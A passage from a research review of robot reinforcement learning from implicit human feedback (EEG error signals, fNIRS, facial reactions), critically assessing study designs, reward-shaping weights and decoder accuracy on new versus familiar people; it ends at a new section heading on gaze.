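The robots in those experiments had little to learn. The gesture arm had to match at most four gestures to four moves, and NAO adjusted 16 probabilities. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the actions, can handle much harder tasks, but it needs far more trial and error than a person could watch. In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a robot acted once every 1.5 seconds so that the brain's responses to successive actions did not overlap. At that pace, a person can judge 1,000 actions in 25 minutes. A single training run for a simulated arm may take 250,000 steps, which a person would need 104 hours to judge.

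A simulated robot can take its 250,000 steps quickly and without breaking anything, but the simulator doesn't supply the person's reactions. Researchers have therefore extrapolated from short recorded sessions, replayed EEG from older experiments, or generated artificial feedback with a known error rate.

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded EEG from five people watching a program play simple grid games. Feedback on every move sped up learning, but they consider it impractical to collect and warn that wrong labels can destabilise training. They therefore showed people randomly generated games before the agent began to learn, so the people never saw the agent that learned from them. They then fitted a reward function to the decoded responses in a way that tolerated some wrong labels. They report learning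 up to 2.25 times as fast, with 76 per cent fewer responses needed.

### Adding a brain signal to the reward

The usual way to combine a decoder with a task is reward shaping. At each step the agent receives

r_total = r_env + α × r_hf

Here r_env is the task reward. It is often sparse, meaning that the agent gains reward for finishing, loses reward for a collision, and otherwise gets no information about how it is doing. The decoder supplies the human-feedback term, r_hf, at every step. The designer chooses the weight α, which sets how much the feedback counts relative to the task reward.

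With a yes-or-no decoder, r_hf might be −1 for a detected ErrP and +1 otherwise, as in the reaching experiments. Some newer systems use the decoder's probability p that the person perceived an error:

r_hf = 0.5 − p

The agent loses 0.5α when the decoder gives an error probability of 1 and gains 0.5α when the probability is 0. At 0.5, the term is zero. The agent therefore loses less for a barely detected error than for an obvious one. This is an improvement only if the probabilities are roughly right, so that about nine in ten of the actions that score 0.9 looked wrong to the person.

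To see what happens when the weight is too large, suppose that an arm can carry a can to its goal in ten steps and receive a task reward of 1, or hold still for ten steps and receive none. The route passes close to a bottle. The decoder wrongly gives p = 0.7 on every step of the route and p = 0.3 on every motionless step. (All these figures are invented.) Each step of the route then lowers the total reward by 0.2α, and each motionless step raises it by 0.2α.

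| Weight α | Carrying the can | Holding still | Better choice for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | Carry |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Carry |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | Hold still |

If the weight is above 0.25, the robot gets more reward by doing nothing. This limit also depends on the length of the task, because the feedback arrives at every step and the task reward arrives only once. If the route took 100 steps, the limit would be 0.025.

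The harm comes from a decoder that is wrong in the same way every time. Random mistakes average out over many steps, which is how the devices in the reaching experiments could learn from a mediocre decoder. When mistakes are random, a larger weight makes the reward noisier but doesn't make the wrong choice more rewarding. Researchers usually simulate random mistakes, but real decoders may well make consistent ones, for instance by reacting to any sudden movement.

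Xu and colleagues mention a form of reward shaping that cannot change which behaviour is best, but it typically requires the designer to score the agent's situations in advance. Simply adding a decoder's output to the reward could change which behaviour is best.

### Using brain signals only to guide exploration

Akinola and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the brain signal out of the final reward. They calibrated a decoder on about 600 robot actions. The person then watched a simulated wheeled robot for 25 minutes while a small network learned, from 1,000 decoded responses, which actions tended to pass without an ErrP. The robot followed this network as it learned, so the person saw it improve. The person could then leave while a second learner trained on the sparse task reward alone. At first the small network chose the actions in 80 per cent of the second learner's attempts, but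 this share fell to zero by the middle of training. A bad decoder could therefore slow learning without changing what counted as success.

Before recording anyone, they tested the method with artificial feedback that was right 55, 60 or 70 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent or better, the robot learned to reach its goal around obstacles, which it failed to do from the sparse reward alone. The results with seven people fitted this well. Feedback helped when it came from the five people whose decoders were 60 to 67 per cent accurate, but feedback from the other two, whose decoders were 56 and 57 per cent accurate, could not guide the learning. The task was modest, with a fixed goal and a starting point that varied within a 20-centimetre square.

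*Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* (Vukelić, Bui and colleagues, 2023) extended this method to a simulated three-dimensional robot arm and to dry electrodes, which need no gel and are much quicker to put on. The arm had to move a block past a wall to a target. Before each move, an arrow showed the direction of the shortest path, and the participants judged whether the arm followed it. Because they could judge each move from the arrow, they did not need any beliefs about how the arm worked.

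In their first experiment, the arm moved wrongly on 20 per cent of trials. The best decoder had an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 for nine people with gel electrodes and 0.84 for seven people with dry ones. The second experiment compared implicit feedback from three people wearing dry electrodes with explicit feedback from three others, who pressed a key after each move to say whether it was correct. Each person gave 1,000 labels. The researchers used the key presses twice, once as typed and once with a 30 per cent chance of reversing each answer to imitate a poor decoder. They then trained the arm for 8,000 attempts without anyone watching. In the table, a score of 1 would mean that the arm always succeeded by the shortest route.

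| Source of guidance | Quality of the labels | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (sparse task reward only) | – | 0.23 |
| EEG, one person | Area under curve 0.77 | 0.59 |
| EEG, one person | Area under curve 0.65 | 0.33 |
| EEG, one person | Area under curve 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Keys as typed, three people | 100% as intended | 0.65, 0.62, 0.63 |
| Keys with reversals, the same three | About 70% as intended | 0.69, 0.48, 0.67 |

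Vukelić and colleagues conclude that implicit feedback performed comparably to explicit feedback. Two of the three EEG results come close to those from explicit feedback, but the best of them came from a decoder barely better than chance. Corrupting the key presses also raised the score for two of the three people.

Part of the explanation may be imprecise measurement. Each decoder's figure rests on about 60 test trials, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way, so the decoder that scored at chance may have been moderately accurate. Much of the gain may also have had little to do with the content of the feedback, because an arm that follows any consistent guidance, even poor guidance, may travel further than one that moves at random and so find the target more often. The study did not include a guide trained on random labels, which would have shown how much of the improvement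 came from consistency alone.

All three live decoders did worse than the 0.84 average from the first experiment. Among other differences, errors were now as common as correct moves during calibration, so any part of the brain's response that depends on errors being rare would have disappeared.

### An arm trained on responses to a different robot

Suzie Kim and her colleagues at Korea University, a different group from the one behind the gesture experiments, used no live observers. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated arm to pick up a red can and carry it to a goal past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. Their feedback term was 1 − p. Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, describes the same experiments with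 the same table of results, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

The arm trained for 150,000 steps, five times with each of 12 people's decoders. In the last third of training, it succeeded on 39 per cent of test attempts with the brain-based reward, on none with the sparse reward alone, and on 54 per cent with a dense reward that the researchers had designed by hand to keep the arm near an ideal path. Kim and colleagues call the 39 and 54 per cent results comparable, which seems generous, although the variation between runs was large. The arm's path was no more efficient with the brain-based reward than with the sparse one (0.59 against 0.60).

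The EEG came from the public recordings of Ehrlich and Cheng, whose participants pressed an arrow key and watched NAO turn its head. Their task involved no arm, can or obstacle. Ehrlich and Cheng advise against using a decoder on a new task without recalibrating it. Kim and colleagues avoided that problem in a sense, because their decoder only processed responses to head turns. But they then needed a rule for choosing which recorded head-turn response to play back when the simulated arm made a given move. The July paper mentions feeding "time-aligned" segments to the decoder through a buffer, but does not give that rule.

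The interpretation of the result depends on the rule the program used to choose EEG segments. If it played a response to a wrong head turn whenever the simulator counted the arm's move as wrong, then the simulator already supplied the right answer and the EEG only added realistic noise. The study would then be a more realistic version of the artificial feedback that Akinola and colleagues used. If the program played the segments in an order unrelated to what the arm was doing, the feedback carried no information about the arm, and any benefit must have had another cause.

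The arm could not have learned the 12 people's preferences in either case. Kim and colleagues present the method as a way for a robot to learn unspoken wishes, such as how much room to leave around a bottle, and they say the arm took longer paths because it was following such preferences. But nobody in the dataset had expressed any view about bottles, and the researchers had defined their standard path in advance.

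#### How much weight to give the decoder

The July paper also compared three weights, and the largest, 0.7, gave the best results. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), which followed four months later, examined the weight more closely. Its simulated seven-joint arm had to reach an object among obstacles and carry it to a goal. The feedback term was now 0.5 − p, and each run lasted 250,000 steps. The EEG again came from Ehrlich and Cheng's head-turn recordings, so nobody had watched this arm either, and this paper also leaves out the matching rule.

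| Weight α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

The arm succeeded least often and collided least often at a weight of 0.5. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong feedback made it overcautious, much like the arm in the numerical example that gets more reward by holding still. That is plausible, but the figures are too noisy to rely on, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45 for the success rates and 9 to 16 for the collisions. They also conclude that small to moderate weights reduced collisions, but the average number of collisions in their results rose at weights of 0.1 and 0.2.

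The researchers used 0.3, the best weight from this comparison, with all 12 decoders rather than choosing a separate weight for each person. Learning was faster than with the sparse reward for nearly everyone, which suggests that one weight can work for people with decoders of different quality. The result does not show whether a smaller weight would have worked better for someone with a weak decoder.

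The change of formula cannot explain why 0.7 worked best in July and 0.5 worked worst in November. The two formulas, 1 − p and 0.5 − p, differ only by a constant, and in attempts of fixed length, like the 1,000-step ones in July, adding a constant to every step does not affect which behaviour earns the most. The robots, the task rewards and the length of training may all have contributed. In practice, a designer has to find the weight again for each task, which takes many full training runs.

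### Predicting the brain's response from a driving scene

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) replaced the headset with a network that predicts the brain's response from pictures. Once trained, the network can score every scene the learning agent produces, at about 200 a second.

To train the network, the researchers recorded EEG from people driving in a virtual-reality simulator. The participants closely followed a car that braked without warning every few seconds. The analysis covers 20 of the 32 people recruited, because the others felt sick or did not engage with the task. The researchers looked for the P3, another name for the P300, between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the car ahead began to brake. They split the trials evenly into strong and weak responses and trained the network to predict each trial's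 group from the images. It was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The learning car's reward had the same form as the shaped reward above, with a weight of −1 on the predicted response. The car lost one point for a scene that the network was sure would evoke a strong response, and 100 points for a collision. Other terms penalised standing still and rewarded keeping a sensible distance from the car ahead. In the braking scenario, the car completed 85 per cent of its route on average, compared with 23 per cent for the same learning algorithm without the brain-based term. In a left-turn scenario, the figures were 67 and 60 per cent.

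Zhuang and colleagues also trained a car on explicit preferences. Three people spent about ten hours in total choosing between pairs of short driving clips, and the car trained on their choices completed 73 per cent of the braking route and 63 per cent of the left-turn route. The car trained on predicted brain responses did better in both scenarios, but the differences are uncertain because each method had only five training runs and the results varied widely.

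The drivers in this study reacted to another car's brake lights, not to a self-driving car, and their response was much larger when they had to brake themselves than when the computer braked for them. The network probably learned to recognize dangerous traffic scenes. This is useful for avoiding collisions, but a hazard score computed from the distance and speed of the car ahead might have worked as well. None of the comparison methods replaced the brain-based term with such a score.

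These predictions are less direct evidence about a person's mental model than a live signal, because the network gives a scene the same score regardless of who the passenger is or how long they have known the car. In planning theory terms, the network is another way to specify M_H for a typical person in advance. Its advantage over a questionnaire is that the drivers did not have to put anything into words.

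### Learning from blood oxygenation

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp and measures how much of it returns, which depends on the oxygen in the blood. Active brain tissue draws in more oxygenated blood, but this change builds up over seconds, whereas an ErrP ends within one second. However, fNIRS locates activity more precisely than EEG and is less sensitive to some kinds of interference.

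*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) used a public dataset from 21 people. Some watched a simulated robot arm pick up and place a cube, moved by a near-optimal controller that was set to choose poor actions about half the time. Others steered the arm, and some did both. A decoder classified four-second stretches of the fNIRS signal by how good the robot's action had been. The researchers then gave a new agent the recorded actions and the decoder's classifications.

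Although no one watched this agent learn, the dataset pairs each brain recording with the robot action the person was watching or controlling at that moment, so responses recorded with one robot did not have to be matched to another robot's actions.

They tried three places to insert the verdict. It could alter the reward, the priority with which the agent revisited a stored experience, or the target for the action's Q-value. In each case the new number was

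n = β × (x + c × μ)

where x is the original reward, priority or Q-value, c is the decoder's confidence in its verdict, μ is the typical size of that quantity for actions in the class the decoder chose, and β is an overall scale. Altering the Q-values clearly improved learning, and altering the priorities helped a little. Altering the reward, which is the method in the shaped-reward formula, made almost no difference.

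Santaniello and colleagues describe this last result as consistent with the July 2025 paper, where a brain-based reward performed about as well as a dense one. The agreement is hard to see, because in that paper the brain-based reward raised the success rate from zero to 39 per cent. One possible reason for the difference is that the fNIRS agent used hindsight replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at some other goal. The agent could therefore already learn from its failures and had less need of extra reward.

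When the researchers flipped more of the decoder's classifications at random, the gains from altering the Q-values shrank towards the baseline. This shows that the decoder's accuracy mattered, which the dry-electrode study did not check. But the agent may not have learned what people thought, because the labels used to train the decoder measured how close each action was to a near-optimal controller's, and Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged the actions differently. The decoders were also trained on all the available participants' data, so they may have classified moments they had already seen with labels, which would make them look more accurate than they would be with a new user.

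The brain data helped most when the agent received it at the start of training. It still helped somewhat when the agent was already succeeding on 20 per cent of its attempts, but not at higher success rates.

### Expectations that change as the robot improves

Only two studies, by Akinola and colleagues and by Vukelić and colleagues, had people watch an agent while it learned, and those people left before the main training began. Neither paper reports whether the decoder's accuracy changed during the session. The other studies recorded brain responses before the agent first acted, so its behavior could not affect them.

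A real observer's expectations would probably change a good deal over a long training run. Someone who has watched the arm flail for five minutes will hardly be surprised when it drops the can, but the same drop would be surprising once the arm succeeds nine times out of ten. If the ErrP depends on expectation, live feedback would be weakest early on, when the robot most needs it. The reaching and gesture experiments gave mixed evidence on whether the ErrP depends on expectation, and their sessions were far shorter than a deep-learning run.

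A robot could also earn rewards for a mistake it never corrects, once the person comes to expect it. Suppose the arm always stops just short of the can. The first few times, the decoder gives p = 0.8 and the feedback term is −0.3. After an hour the person expects the arm to stop there, p drops to 0.4, and the term becomes a reward of +0.1. Conversely, a robot that improves can be penalized, since a clever route that the person would not have thought of may look like an error. Neither effect can appear when the program replays recorded responses, because the response to a wrong head turn stays the same however often the robot repeats the mistake.

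Many deep-learning agents, including the arms in both 2025 papers, store past actions with their rewards and learn from them repeatedly. With a live observer, some of those stored rewards would reflect expectations the person no longer held. Akinola and colleagues gave more weight to newer feedback in their robot's memory, which should reduce this problem.

Researchers could test how much this matters without making anyone sit through 104 hours. They could take short clips from the beginning, middle and end of one training run, insert the same mistakes into each, and show the clips in order to people wearing EEG caps, pausing occasionally to ask what they expect the arm to do next. If the response to the same mistake grew as the arm improved, the signal would carry information about people's changing mental models, and replayed recordings would be a poor substitute for an observer. If the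 response stayed the same, replay would be a reasonable shortcut, but the decoder would be detecting bad moves rather than violated expectations.

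## Laboratory studies of facial reactions

A camera can record the facial reactions of anyone who faces it, including bystanders, whereas an EEG decoder works only for someone wearing electrodes. But facial reactions are slower than EEG signals. They can last ten seconds or more and may mix surprise with amusement, annoyance or politeness.

### From video to an alarm

In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022) tested whether ordinary video of a face is enough to detect a robot's mistakes. Twenty-three people guided a robot arm by hand to teach it to unpack pasta boxes from a crate. The arm then placed one box correctly and dropped the other. The participants did not know that its movements were pre-programmed and unaffected by their teaching.

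A program called OpenFace estimated the intensity of 17 facial action units three times a second, using whichever of two cameras gave the more confident reading. A small neural network then classified the 17 values as "error" or "no error". Each "error" classification counted for up to one point, depending on the network's confidence. The system added up the points from the last 11 classifications, which covered 3.67 seconds, and raised an alarm when the total reached six. Even at full confidence, this took about two seconds of "error" classifications, so a brief twitch could not trigger the alarm. The system then estimated that the mistake began at the earliest "error" classification in the window.

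All 23 people said they saw the error. Their faces began to change an average of half a second after the drop and took about 12 seconds to return to normal. Two people showed no visible reaction, and two others reacted whenever the arm picked something up, so the researchers left all four out of the training data. They tested the detector on each of the other 19 people after training it on the remaining 18. It detected every drop, with a typical delay of 3.25 seconds, and raised 0.61 false alarms per trial. Each trial contained one drop, so about five in eight alarms were correct.

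Sixteen of the 17 action units differed significantly in intensity between error and error-free moments. The test treated successive video frames as separate observations, so it probably overstates the evidence for these differences. The exception was the brow lowerer, which many people would expect to be the clearest sign of a problem. This may be because people also lower their brows when they concentrate. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026) interprets brow movements that software had classified as negative as signs of concentration. If the participants were watching the arm intently, their brows may already have been low before it dropped the box.

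Every false alarm was a response to something else the robot did, such as placing an object correctly. Some people looked relieved when the robot got something right after an error. Stiber and colleagues conclude that the detector needs context to tell good actions from bad. Someone who doubts her lesson worked may react strongly when the robot succeeds. The success would violate her expectations, even though her reaction counts as a false alarm here.

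The researchers also ran the detector in real time with five new people, who taught the arm to sort plastic pipes into bins. The arm made three kinds of error, most of them new to the detector. The detector missed 27 per cent of the errors, and its typical delay rose to six seconds. When the arm made a sorting error, such as putting a pipe in the wrong bin, people reacted on average 0.7 seconds before the coders were certain an error was happening. That average comes from only a few errors, and the timing varied widely. But anyone who reacted early must have been comparing the arm's path with one they had predicted, because the arm had not yet finished doing anything wrong.

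Even an early reaction would not show why she had predicted that path. The pasta-box teachers might have believed that the arm understood their lesson, that it had a firm grip, or both. Stiber and colleagues asked people in a questionnaire how much they blamed themselves for the drop, and most blamed themselves very little. The group later built a live error-detection system based on action units.

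### Learning a reward from faces

An alarm can stop a robot, but it does not indicate what the robot should do instead. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a general method for learning a task from people's reactions. People using earlier systems knew they were supposed to teach with their faces, but Cui and colleagues told participants only that they were recording reactions for research.

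The first stage uses a task whose rewards the researchers already know. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated bus drive around a grid. It earned six dollars for picking up a passenger, lost one for hitting a roadblock and lost five for hitting a parked car. The observers held their money in poker chips and gained or lost chips with the bus's score, which gave them a stake in the result. The bus switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, partly because the researchers thought that violating the observers' expectations would provoke more reactions.

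OpenFace extracted action units and head movements from the video. A neural network then learned to use the observer's reaction to estimate the probability that an event had been worth −5, −1 or +6. The network received no information about the game, so the researchers could try the same mapping on a different task.

To see whether the faces contained enough information, six of the researchers first attempted the task themselves. They watched video of the observer alongside replays in which coloured masks hid what each object was, and ranked the three kinds of object by value. Their average score on Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for guessing, was 0.21. They therefore put about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The best researcher got 78 per cent right, and one did worse than chance.

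In the second stage, the program uses the mapping to work out rewards it does not know. With three objects and three values there are six possibilities, which start out equally likely. After each event, the program multiplies the probability of each possibility by the network's probability for the reward that it assigns to that event. Suppose the bus hits a parked car and the network, judging from the observer's face, gives probabilities of 0.5 for −5, 0.3 for −1 and 0.2 for +6. The bus then picks up a passenger, and the probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. (These numbers are invented.)

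| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | At the start | After the car | After the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

After two ambiguous reactions, the correct answer in the top row is already the most likely.

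Cui and colleagues tested the method in three ways. First, the program ranked the objects significantly better than chance on rounds left out of training, which came from the same 17 people. Ten new people then watched a bus that updated its beliefs from their faces and changed its behaviour as it went. The bus outscored a random policy in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring rewards that led to the best behaviour. Finally, 14 of the original participants watched a real robot arm sort cans from other objects. The program applied the same mapping to score eight arm movements by how positive people's faces looked on average, and its ranking agreed well with the true ranking (τ = 0.70). That ranking pooled about a dozen viewers for each movement, whereas a household robot would usually have one or two.

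The "reward" information in these faces mainly distinguished gaining money from losing it. Reactions to losing one dollar and losing five followed much the same pattern. The observers knew what every object was worth, but the bus chose its targets at random, so the observers had little basis for predicting what it would do. Like the people who taught the reaching devices, they were probably reacting to good and bad outcomes rather than to violated expectations. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out changes in what people expect of the agent, which could significantly affect people's reactions.

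### Familiar faces and new ones

Much of the later work has addressed a simpler question, whether a face shows that something went wrong, using more varied errors. *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (Bremers, Parreira and colleagues, 2023) used webcams to record 54 people at home as they watched 46 short clips, 40 of which showed a person or a robot failing at something. A neural network that classified single video frames reached F1 scores of 90 to 95 per cent, but it had been trained on other frames of the same people.

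Performance on new people was much worse. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used recordings of 45 people from this dataset. The baseline, a network of the same family, was trained on 36 people and tested on the other nine. Its balanced accuracy was 50.4 per cent, almost exactly chance, because it labelled nearly every clip a failure. The two analyses chose and labelled the data differently, so the fall from about 95 to 50 per cent can't be attributed entirely to the change from familiar to new faces. Three teams entered valid models, and each beat the baseline on at least one task.

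The bystander study *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025) compared familiar and new people within one experiment. Participants wore a neckband with two infrared cameras pointing up at the chin, which could follow the face even when the wearer turned away from the screen. They first spent about five minutes copying expressions in front of a phone that measured their faces in three dimensions. A network learned from these recordings to reconstruct 52 facial movements and head angle from the view under the chin. Participants then watched 30 clips, ten each of human failures, robot failures and ordinary events. The analysis covers 25 people.

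On people it had not been trained on, the best decoder was right 65.8 per cent of the time with the neckband and 60.6 per cent with OpenFace data from a camera in front of the person. Always answering "no failure" would have been right about 58 per cent of the time. When the decoder trained on 5 per cent of a person's own data, its accuracy on the rest of that person's data rose to 84.7 per cent with the neckband and 78.8 per cent with the front camera.

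Some of this improvement probably comes from learning how a particular person reacts. But the researchers drew the 5 per cent at random from the whole session, which at 12 samples a second means one every 1.7 seconds on average. For most test samples, the training data therefore probably included the same person watching the same clip a moment earlier or later. The decoder could have learned that someone was leaning to the left during a particular failure clip. Training on some of a person's clips and testing on others would show how much of the gain remains without this overlap.

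The same problem affects another high score more severely. Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025), in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, recorded 26 people talking to a robot that failed several times in succession. Their models, trained separately for each person, distinguished video frames before the first error from frames after it with 93.5 per cent accuracy. The researchers shuffled the frames before dividing them into training and test sets, so nearly identical frames could appear in both. The correct label also changed only once per session, so a gradual change in posture or lighting would have helped the models. Accuracy fell to 74 per cent when the models were trained on reactions to the first error and tested on reactions to later ones. Liu and colleagues did not test the models on new people.

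#### A direct test of expectations

The 2026 competition also included a task that bears more directly on mental models, because the labels were people's expectations, regardless of what happened next. Twenty-nine people watched clips of robots or people in action that stopped before the outcome, and predicted whether things would end well or badly. The decoder had to infer each person's prediction from about two seconds of video of their face. The baseline's area under the ROC curve was 0.564 on new people, only slightly better than chance. Better models may improve on this, and a longer clip might give people time to react, but there is little sign so far that a decoder can infer what a new person expects from their face.

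The webcam dataset could support a related test. After each clip, participants separately rated how far they agreed that events had unfolded as expected and that the task had succeeded. These ratings could distinguish an unexpected success from a predictable failure. Bremers and colleagues instead trained their detector to recognise reactions and failures, and the competition used labels based on the clips' content. Training one decoder on each rating and comparing how well they work on new people would show whether facial reactions depend more on surprise or on failure.

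### Mistakes that leave no visible trace

The recipe conversations recorded by Janssens and colleagues gave an even less encouraging result. The decoder did no better than chance, and human judges were right only 56 per cent of the time, with individual scores ranging from 35 to 70 per cent. For more than half of the exchanges that contained a mistake, most judges wrongly answered "no mistake".

The nature of the mistakes probably explains part of the difference from the pasta-box study. A falling box is sudden and easy to see, while a robot that gives too much information goes wrong gradually, over a sentence or two. The recipe robot's mistakes also had no consequences for the people using it, whereas the bus cost its observers money. In a conversation, people also move their mouths to speak, which may hide a reaction or look like one.

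Everyone in the pasta-box study said they had seen an error, so the researchers' labels and the participants' own would have been nearly the same. The choice of label matters more in conversation, where an irrelevant remark might strike one user as a mistake and another as small talk. Janssens and colleagues avoided that problem by using each person's own button presses as labels, but their decoder then had to detect reactions to mistakes that people noticed and kept to themselves, which is harder than detecting reactions to obvious, planned failures.

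The studies also differ technically. To keep the data manageable, Janssens and colleagues gave their decoder only the three moments in each exchange when the face moved most. In a check on 20 exchanges, this method found 61 per cent of the moments that people had marked as important. The decoder may therefore have missed some reactions, although the human judges saw the whole exchange and did little better. Janssens and colleagues also tested the decoder only on people who were not in its training data. Liu and colleagues' robot made mistakes in conversation as well, so studying speech rather than physical tasks cannot alone explain the difference between 93.5 per cent and chance.

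| Study | Errors | Source of the label | People in the test | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiber and colleagues | Dropped box | Researchers, from the video | New | All 19 drops caught, 0.61 false alarms per trial | – |
| Bremers and colleagues, webcams | Failures in clips | Researchers or content of the clip | Familiar | F1 of 90–95% | About 50% |
| Parreira and colleagues, 2026 | Failures in clips | Content of the clip | New | 50.4% (balanced) | 50% |
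| Parreira and colleagues, neckband | Failures in clips | Content of the clip | New | 65.8% | 58% |
| Parreira and colleagues, neckband | Failures in clips | Content of the clip | Familiar | 84.7% | About 58% |
| Liu and colleagues | Failures in conversation | Before or after the first error | Familiar | 93.5% | Not reported |
| Janssens and colleagues | Failures in conversation | The user's button press | New | 0.48 (area under curve) | 0.50 |

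Of the detectors tested on new people, only the pasta-box detector worked well. Its study also used the most obvious robot error, and the main result excludes the four people who reacted to nothing or to everything. For subtle mistakes, a robot would probably do better to ask people than to watch their faces.

### A robot that usually failed

The medical dataset *RFM-HRI* adds people's own accounts of what they felt. Its robot was a crash cart, a wheeled cabinet of emergency supplies, that used speech and lights to direct people to the right drawer. Forty-one people took part, 12 of them health workers in a hospital. An operator secretly controlled the cart. In a typical session, the cart worked properly in one of five trials. In the other four, it gave an incomplete instruction, paused for three seconds, failed to understand a request or indicated the wrong drawer.

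The dataset contains 214 samples with facial action units, head position and transcripts. Participants watched recordings of themselves and then chose the main emotion they had felt on each trial. After failures, 31 per cent chose confusion, 26 per cent annoyance and only 5 per cent surprise. After successes, surprise was the most common answer, at 31 per cent.

One would expect this if people had learned that the robot usually failed. A detector that responded only to surprise would have raised alarms about six times as often after successes as after failures. The evidence is limited because this analysis included only 36 successes, some of which came before people had seen many failures. Participants could choose only one emotion, so someone who reported confusion may also have been surprised. Still, the result illustrates the difference between surprise and error better than most of the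 decoding studies, in which the robot was usually right.

Reported emotions also changed over the session. Confusion was the main emotion on 45 per cent of first trials, and the odds of reporting it fell by about a quarter with each further trial. The odds of frustration rose by about a third. A decoder trained on someone's first, confused reaction might therefore miss a later, irritated one. This may be one reason Liu and colleagues' models did worse on later errors. The paper that reports these changes analyses reported emotions and does not train a decoder, so it is not yet known whether people's faces changed in the same way.

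### What a smile means

Cui and colleagues found that smiles were among the most common reactions to their bus but were not strongly linked to gains or losses. Several earlier learning systems had treated smiles as approval. Frowning brows tended to follow bad events and nods tended to follow good ones, typically after about a second and a half.

In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) had 11 people teach a small humanoid robot to dance the hokey pokey. The robot sometimes added moves or left some out. Smiles rose from 0.07 per demonstration when the robot danced correctly to 0.15 when it made a mistake, frowns from 0.21 to 0.53, lowered brows from 0.06 to 0.26, and head shakes from 0.01 to 0.21. In their discussion, Hayes and colleagues associate smiles and nods with correct dancing, but in their counts both were about twice as common during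 mistakes.

If these rates held more widely, a smile would roughly double the odds that the robot had made a mistake, and a lowered brow would multiply them by about four. Eleven people are too few for reliable estimates, however, and the brow result conflicts with the pasta-box study, where lowered brows were the only movement that did not distinguish errors. Still, a robot that treated every smile as a reward could learn to make mistakes that people find amusing.

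Studies differ on whether amusement lasts over repeated errors. Some of the dance teachers seemed to find the first mistake funny and reacted negatively to later ones. In *Calling for Backup* (2026), a study of 59 children aged eight to ten, amusement stayed fairly constant over three robot errors, while confusion peaked after the second and frustration became the most common reaction by the third. A child can therefore smile at a failure they have come to expect as well as at one that surprises them.

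People also smile at robots to be sociable. In the study of older adults, participants smiled at a robot about as often as at a human conversation partner. Software classified 14 people as happy for more than half of their time with the robot, and 13 for more than half of their time with the human. A robot would need a measure of how much a person was already smiling to interpret a smile after a mistake.

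### Expressive and inexpressive people

Three of the 11 dance teachers showed hardly any reaction, even to mistakes that they later reported. Another produced 77.5 coded reactions, against an average of 32. The researchers could easily guess whether this expressive teacher would give the robot a "negative" or an "affirmative", but found it very hard to guess for the other three. One person frowned, sighed, closed their eyes and looked away, then told the robot that it had danced correctly.

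For a person who rarely reacts, the decoder's hit rate may be no higher than its false-alarm rate, in which case neither an alarm nor its absence is evidence about what they believe. A robot that used an average hit rate for everyone would wrongly treat this person's blank face as evidence that it had met their expectations. Personal calibration can help. When Stiber and colleagues adapted their detector using one trial from each of the five people in the pipe-sorting task, its typical delay on the remaining trials fell by 0.74 seconds. But calibration cannot help a detector find a reaction that never appears, and a short session may not cover the full range of a person's reactions, because Bremers and colleagues saw the same person react differently to different clips.

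There is much less evidence on culture. Stiber and colleagues cite research showing that the same expression can mean different things in different cultures, and Hayes and colleagues point out that nodding and head-shaking vary between regions. But none of the experiments described here compares reactions to robot errors across cultures. The dance teachers were all native English speakers living in the United States, and nearly all the children were Portuguese. Cui and colleagues warn that their mapping may work less well for groups poorly represented in the training data.

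The webcam dataset could provide a first comparison. Its participants lived in several countries, with at least six each in South Africa, Portugal, Poland, Mexico and Italy, and all saw clips from the same set. Six people are too few to describe a country, but researchers could train a decoder without one country's participants and then test it on them to see whether it fails badly there.

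## Laboratory studies of gaze and hesitation

Unlike a facial reaction, gaze has a direction, but people constantly look around for reasons unrelated to surprise. A detector therefore has to find departures from how they normally watch a robot. Hesitation is similarly ambiguous, since people may stop a hand movement because the robot puzzles them or because they are thinking about their next step.

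### Measuring where people look

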